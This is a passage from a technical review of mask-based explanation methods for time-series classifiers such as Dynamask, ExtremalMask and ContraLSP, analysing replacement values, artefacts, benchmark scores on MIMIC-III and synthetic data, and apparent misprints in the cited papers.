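Preservation replaces most of the series, so its altered inputs can contain many contradictions of this kind. The optimiser avoids contradictions that disturb the prediction, because they raise the loss, but keeps any that happen to push the output back towards the original. On MIMIC-III the output is a single probability, and the optimiser can adjust 1,488 mask entries to match it. An altered record that resembles no patient could therefore produce the original probability because of its contradictions rather than the values the mask kept.

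Deletion leaves most of the series unchanged, but its objective favours any replacement that changes the prediction, however unnatural. Suppose replacing an input shifts the log-odds at random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Replacing 149 randomly chosen inputs would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.24. The deletion game picks the 149 inputs whose replacement lowers the log-odds most, by about 0.035 each. If the effects are additive, they lower the log-odds by 5.2 in total, enough to reduce a probability of 88% to about 4%. The mask would appear very successful even though no single input mattered much. Adversarial examples also combine many small changes that push the prediction in one direction.

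Preservation works better on this example. Replacing all 1,488 inputs would typically shift the log-odds by only 0.8, and keeping the right 15 or so would undo that shift. With an L1 penalty, the mask would be nearly empty, which is close to the truth. An area constraint of 10% would still force the mask to mark 149 inputs, chosen mostly arbitrarily.

However, preservation can also produce false evidence. Wagner and colleagues used a version of the preservation game without their defence and produced evidence for absent objects in all 1,000 of their photographs.

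### Artefacts in deletion masks

Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts when they optimised the plain deletion objective. On a photograph of a cup, the mask added intricate swirls along the rim, and the network misclassified the picture. Constant colours and noise produced such artefacts more easily than blurring did, because they can create sharp contrasts. Replacing isolated readings in a time series with zero carries a similar risk, since it can create a jump on both sides of each reading.

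Their revised objective is

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau),m))\big]$$

The last term is the class score averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph by up to three pixels, so a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels loses its effect. The middle term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi also learn a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold in each direction, so each value covers 64 pixels.

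They set $\beta = 3$, which penalizes gradual edges less than abrupt ones. A rise from 0 to 1 in a single step has a penalty of 1, but four steps of 0.25 have a total penalty of 0.06. Dynamask's penalty on jumps in time is 1 in both cases, so it limits the number of edges without making them more gradual.

A coarse mask, with each value covering six hours of one feature, would help in the random example above because the six random effects would partly cancel. Choosing the most harmful tenth of these blocks would then lower the log-odds by 2.1 instead of 5.2, and the probability would fall from 88% to 47%. Real evidence that lasted all six hours would keep its full effect. But a coarse mask would do badly on the Hidden Markov benchmark, where the relevant feature can change at every step.

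For Dynamask's clinical deletion masks, Crabbé and van der Schaar gave each of the 1,488 inputs its own mask value instead of using a coarse grid, and set the weight of the smoothness penalty to zero. The main safeguard was replacing values with a moving average, which prevents extreme values but can still create contradictions between features.

Fong and Vedaldi also checked whether their masks depended on the replacement used to train them. They blurred the learned masks, converted them to on/off masks at a range of thresholds, and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using constant colour, noise or blur as the replacement. The class scores fell quickly with all three. This is good evidence that the masks had found regions that mattered, because a finely tuned artefact would probably have lost its effect once the mask was simplified and the replacement changed.

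In another test, they fitted deletion masks to adversarial photographs, which the network mislabelled because of added noise. Applying the masks restored the network's original label in 40.6% of cases. A deletion mask can thus help to expose a fragile pattern when a prediction depends on one.

### Contrastive replacement values

ContraLSP, the method in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, is designed to make replacement values both realistic and uninformative. It uses the preservation objective and, like ExtremalMask, trains a recurrent network to produce the replacement values. It also trains the network to make each replacement series resemble those of a different group.

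The method first sorts the replacement series in a batch into two clusters. For each series $x^r$, it then computes the average distance $D_{\text{own}}$ to the nearest members of the same cluster and the average distance $D_{\text{other}}$ to random members of the other cluster. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}} = \max(0,\; D_{\text{other}}-D_{\text{own}}-b) + \lVert x^r\rVert_1$$

with $b = 1$. Contrastive learning normally pulls similar examples together, but here the loss pulls each series towards the other cluster. If the clusters correspond to healthy and sick patients, a sick patient's masked readings would receive values more typical of a healthy patient.

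Nothing guarantees that they do, because the clustering uses neither labels nor the model's predictions and could separate patients by age instead. The paper acknowledges that the resulting counterfactuals may not be strong enough. The printed loss is also weaker than its description, which calls for $D_{\text{other}}$ to be smaller than $D_{\text{own}}$ by a margin. That would require $+b$ in the first term, but the printed loss has $-b$, so the term is already zero when $D_{\text{other}}$ is larger than $D_{\text{own}}$ by up to 1.

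ContraLSP also replaces the L1 penalty on the mask. Each mask entry is a gate with a learned level $\mu'$, to which training adds random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\delta$:

$$m = \min\big(1,\max(0,\mu'+\epsilon)\big), \qquad \text{penalty} = P(\mu'+\epsilon > 0)$$

The penalty is the probability that the gate is at least partly open. With $\delta = 0.5$, it is 0.73 at a level of 0.3 and 0.98 at a level of 1. Raising an entry from 0.3 to 1 therefore adds 0.25, whereas the L1 penalty would add 0.7. This gives half-open gates a relatively large penalty and encourages entries close to 0 or 1. Each feature has its own network, called the trend function, which adjusts the levels to follow the series over time.

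The paper tests ContraLSP on the Hidden Markov benchmark and on Switch-Feature, a dataset with three hidden states, each with a different relevant feature. The states last 20 steps on average, and each occurs about a third of the time. A mask that always marked the same feature would have a precision of at most about 0.38 on Switch-Feature, compared with 0.90 on the Hidden Markov benchmark as printed. A high score on Switch-Feature is therefore much better evidence that a mask tracks changes in which feature is relevant.

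| Method | Switch-Feature AUP | Switch-Feature AUR | Hidden Markov AUP | Hidden Markov AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Without the contrastive term | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Without the trend function | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Dynamask | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The contrastive term adds only 0.01 or 0.02 to each score. The trend function adds more to precision. Even without the contrastive term, ContraLSP has a higher AUR than ExtremalMask on both datasets. Most of ContraLSP's advantage therefore seems to come from the gates and the trend function, not from the replacement values. Dynamask's AUP on the Hidden Markov benchmark was 0.88 in 2021, 0.711 in Enguehard's rerun and 0.36 in this comparison, so its scores depend heavily on the setup.

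The penalty on the size of the replacement values matters more than the contrastive part. ContraLSP multiplies $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}}$, which includes both terms, by a weight $\beta$, set to 2 on Switch-Feature. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the AUP from 0.98 to 0.18 and the AUR from 0.80 to 0.01. Removing only the contrastive part has almost no effect, so the size penalty must account for most of this drop. If the penalty is too weak, the network can copy the inputs and leave the mask nearly empty, as in ExtremalMask.

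The paper also measures how far the altered data are from the original data on two synthetic datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the distributions are more similar. On Rare-Time, it is 0.022 for ExtremalMask, 0.039 for ContraLSP, 0.052 for zeros and 0.073 for averages. The order is the same on the other dataset. ExtremalMask's result agrees with the replication by Fan and colleagues, who found no off-distribution inputs. But a network that copied every series exactly would get a perfect score without hiding any information. As the ContraLSP paper points out, ExtremalMask builds its replacements from the series it is explaining, so they may still contain information that the mask should remove.

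### Generated series and straight lines

TimeX++ uses a generator network to produce the whole altered series, which should resemble the training data and get the same output from the original classifier. In the tests of *CoLaX*, TimeX++ reached an AUPRC of 0.660 on heart recordings, compared with 0.472 for TimeX and 0.328 for Dynamask, though a method may find the spike in each heartbeat with little help from the classifier. TimeX++ did much worse on two synthetic datasets, MCC-E and MTC-E, in which the meaning of a short pattern depends on the rest of the series. Its AUPRC was 0.368 on one and 0.242 on the other, so realistic inputs are not enough to produce a good explanation.

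CoLaX uses a much simpler replacement, a straight line between the readings on either side of the masked segment. In the earlier heart-rate example of 80, 82, 120, 84 and 81, interpolation replaces the 120 with 83, which removes the spike almost completely without creating a jump. Dynamask's blur and moving average give higher values, 97.6 and 95.3, because both include the 120 in the calculation.

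Linear interpolation works less well for trends. If the heart rate rises steadily from 80 to 120, the straight line between the ends matches the original series, so the replacement removes nothing. A segment that reaches the end of the record has no later reading to connect to, which would be a drawback on MIMIC-III, where the final hours matter most.

CoLaX trains a separate network to find segments that resemble typical short patterns, taking the whole series into account, rather than learning a mask to preserve or delete the prediction. It then replaces different combinations of these segments, runs the classifier on each resulting series, and computes a Shapley value for every segment. Everything outside the candidate segments stays unchanged, so even the most heavily altered series keeps much of the original.

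CoLaX had the highest AUPRC on all four synthetic datasets, on average 30% above the next-best method. On the heart recordings, its AUPRC was 0.741, slightly above ShapeX's 0.723, but ShapeX had the higher AUP and AUR. These results do not show how much the straight lines contributed. The paper's ablations mainly test the use of context. Removing the part of the network that supplies context lowered AUPRC by 48.9% on average.

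### The MIMIC-III results

Replacement values are also used in scoring. The table gives results from Enguehard's two MIMIC-III tests, which replaced the top 20% of inputs with either the patient's averages or zeros. Higher is better for every score. The baseline row shows the best result on each score among the eight competing methods, including Dynamask.

| Method | Cross-entropy, averages | Comprehensiveness, averages | Cross-entropy, zeros | Comprehensiveness, zeros |
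|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.098 | 0.0005 | 0.128 | 0.0001 |
| ExtremalMask, plain zeros | 0.116 | 0.014 | 0.305 | 0.096 |
| ExtremalMask, one-way network | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.344 | 0.122 |
| ExtremalMask, two-way network | 0.118 | 0.015 | 0.318 | 0.109 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.357 | 0.174 |

Enguehard's main comparison used the two-way network, which reads the series forwards and backwards. This version beat every baseline on both tests, but its lead in cross-entropy was smaller when the replacement values were averages (0.020) than when they were zeros (0.190).

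One reason for the difference is that the patient's own average is often a weak replacement. If a patient's blood pressure has been low for all 48 hours, the average is low too, and the model receives almost the same record. Age, gender and ethnicity do not change during the stay, so replacing them with their averages has no effect. These three features make up 144 of the 1,488 inputs. A mask that correctly marked all of them would fill almost half of the 298 places in the test without improving its score.

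Another reason is that testing with zeros repeats the kind of alteration ExtremalMask's mask was fitted to. The replications found that its network mostly outputs values near zero in the preservation game. Some baselines never used zeros in this way. ExtremalMask's lead with averages is smaller, but it is better evidence that the ranking does not depend on one choice of replacement values.

In the zero test on standardised data, replacing the readings furthest from zero changes the record most, whether or not the model relies on them. A simple control, ranking inputs by their absolute value without using the model, would show how much of a method's score comes from the size of the change.

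### How much the learned values add

Enguehard's plain-zero version, which switches off the replacement network, accounts for 0.018 of the two-way network's 0.020 lead with averages and 0.177 of its 0.190 lead with zeros. Enguehard suggests that zeros perform well because, on this dataset, zero is the average over all patients, so it removes more of a patient's own information than Dynamask's averages over time.

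The one-way network, which reads only forwards, did a little better than the two-way one. Enguehard had expected the opposite, because the two-way network can also use later readings. But the differences are small. With averages, all three versions score between 0.116 and 0.122, with standard deviations over five runs between 0.004 and 0.008.

Two column headings appear to be swapped in Enguehard's comparison of the networks with zeros. It lists the two-way network's cross-entropy as 0.109 and its comprehensiveness as 0.318, while the main results list them as 0.318 and 0.109. The table above follows the main results. With the headings as printed, no version would have a higher cross-entropy with zeros than with averages.

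The penalty weights affect the results far more than the network does. Enguehard tried a grid of weights on MIMIC-III, using the test with zeros. Lowering the weight on the mask from 1 to 0.01 raised cross-entropy from 0.284 to 0.534 and reduced the share of unchanged predictions from 94.7% to 88.1%. Even with both weights at 1, cross-entropy is 0.284 in the grid and 0.318 in the main comparison, a larger difference than the one between plain zeros and the two-way network.

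A plausible reason is that the test always replaces 298 inputs. A heavy penalty may push so many mask entries to zero that fewer than 298 inputs have a meaningful rank, so the rest are chosen more or less arbitrarily. A lighter penalty keeps more of the inputs in a meaningful order. It would also produce a larger mask that is harder to read, but this does not worsen its score on the removal test. On the Hidden Markov benchmark, the same low weight reduced AUP to 0.51.

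ContraLSP beat ExtremalMask on seven of the eight MIMIC-III scores. However, the ContraLSP paper chose its own method's weights from a grid of results on this same kind of removal test, while it ran ExtremalMask with the settings supplied in ExtremalMask's code. With a mask weight of 0.01, Enguehard's ExtremalMask reached a cross-entropy of 0.534 on the zero test, well above ContraLSP's 0.357. The published lead is therefore weak evidence that contrastive replacement values are better. A fair comparison would tune both methods on one set of patients and test them on another.

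### Whether masks change with the replacement rule

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested how much Dynamask's masks depend on the replacement rule. They fitted masks to 100 series from the Hidden Markov benchmark with each of their three rules and measured how often the masks agreed about an input. The Gaussian blur and moving average masks agreed on 85% of inputs, and the past-only average masks agreed with each of the other two on 80%. The AUROC was 0.90 for the blur and the moving average and 0.86 for the past-only average.

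Agreement of 80% overstates how similar two masks are, because most inputs are irrelevant and the masks can agree by leaving them unmarked. Two masks that each marked a random third of the inputs would agree on 56%. If two masks each mark 200 of the 600 inputs and agree on 80% overall, they share 140 marked inputs, and each marks 60 that the other does not. At 85% agreement, they share 155. Changing the rule would therefore replace between a fifth and a third of the marked inputs.

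All three rules use averages of nearby readings, so the test compares fairly similar alternatives. Replacing readings with zeros could produce masks that differ more, especially for a feature that stays far from its dataset average. The benchmark also makes agreement easier. Feature 3 is relevant at about nine steps in ten, according to the printed figures, so two masks could agree simply because both mark it at nearly every step.

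The replacement rule used in scoring deserves the same kind of check. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) describes 16 ways to replace inputs when testing an explanation. Nine replace single time points, and seven replace stretches covering a tenth of the series. The replacement values include zeros, averages, inverted values, random values and values deliberately outside the normal range. Schlegel and Keim replace more and more of the highest-ranked points until the predicted class changes, and record how many replacements that takes.

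They also record the distance between the original and altered series, which helps show whether a prediction might have changed because the ranked inputs were important or because the replacement altered the series unusually much. If two rankings change equally many predictions, there is better evidence that the one with the smaller alteration identifies the inputs the model uses. They hypothesize that a single replacement strategy is not enough to find a suitable explanation method, which is consistent with the large differences between using averages and zeros on MIMIC-III.

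### Whether a test favours masks trained for it

The removal tests resemble the deletion game and the sufficiency test resembles the preservation game, so one might expect each kind of mask to score best on the tests that resemble its game. Enguehard's comparison of the two games on MIMIC-III, which used zeros as the replacement values for scoring, is directly relevant.

| Training objective | Unchanged predictions (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
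|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 94.3% | 0.109 | 0.318 | −0.069 |
| Deletion | 97.7% | −0.025 | 0.079 | 0.053 |

Preservation did better than deletion on all four scores, including the three removal scores. Deletion also had lower comprehensiveness and worse sufficiency than every baseline. Its cross-entropy was lower than every baseline's except that of RETAIN, a model whose attention weights serve as its explanation. RETAIN's cross-entropy is printed as 0.0123, probably a misprint for 0.123, because the ContraLSP paper reports 0.119.

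The negative comprehensiveness is the most informative score. It means that replacing the inputs ranked highest by the deletion mask made the model, on average, 2.5 percentage points more confident in its original prediction. This would happen if the mask were scored in reverse, because its highest values would then mark the inputs that the deletion objective had kept. The Hidden Markov benchmark scores could not show whether the mask was reversed. The MIMIC-III scores are more consistent with a reversed mask, but they have another possible explanation.

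Enguehard's deletion objective pulls the output towards the model's prediction for a record of zeros. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk of death for a patient and a 5% risk for a record of zeros. A good deletion mask for this objective marks the readings that raise the patient's risk. Replacing them makes the model more confident in its original prediction that the patient will survive, so the mask does poorly on all three removal scores. Keeping only those readings could push the risk above 30%, so the mask could do poorly on sufficiency as well, even though it meets its objective.

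The comparison therefore shows that a preservation mask can do well on removal tests without being trained for them, but not that preservation masks are better at finding necessary inputs. ContraLSP's results also support the first point. With zeros as replacement values, ContraLSP beat ExtremalMask on every removal score but was slightly worse on sufficiency, although both methods train masks to preserve the prediction.

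Dynamask lost its lead in Enguehard's rerun. This could be because matched training gives an advantage, but the implementation also changed, so the objective may not be the cause.

A better comparison would give both kinds of mask the same area and make the deletion objective lower the probability of the predicted class, which is what the removal scores measure. It would then test both masks for removal and sufficiency, using some replacement values that neither was trained with. If each objective scored better only on its own test, the scores would mainly reflect how the masks were trained. If one scored better on both tests with all the replacement values, there would be a much stronger case for using it by default.

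### A recommendation from critical care

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, recommend learned masks for models that update their predictions throughout a patient's stay. Their model predicts every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. A seven-day record has 2,016 time steps and 231 features, or 465,696 inputs. They compared 14 explanation methods, including Dynamask and ExtremalMask, on the records of two patients who each had several periods of circulatory failure.

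The gradient, occlusion and related methods produced a separate map for every prediction. Yadav and Subbian found large differences between the maps for two predictions five minutes apart, although the patient's condition would hardly have changed. Several gradient methods also assigned nearly all the importance to the current time step, so their maps gave little information about the hours before the failure. The two mask methods gave smoother maps, with scores that rose as the failure approached.

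These observations are useful but weak evidence that the masks were more faithful to the model. Dynamask and ExtremalMask each produced a single map for the entire stay, so they had no maps for consecutive predictions that could disagree. Fitting a separate mask to each of two neighbouring predictions would have made the comparison fairer. The method itself can also produce smoothness. For example, if ExtremalMask ran with time_interpret's default settings, its mask entries would have stayed close to their starting value of 0.5, as calculated earlier, and the map would look smooth even if the model's behaviour was not.

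Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and did not replace the marked readings to see whether the predictions changed. For these patients, nobody knows which readings the model used. The rising scores before a failure match what a clinician would expect, but a model can rely on something clinicians would not expect, such as a treatment that doctors start when they are already worried. The study also did not compare preservation with deletion or try different replacement values. It supports testing learned masks on continuously updated predictions, but not preferring one objective over the other.
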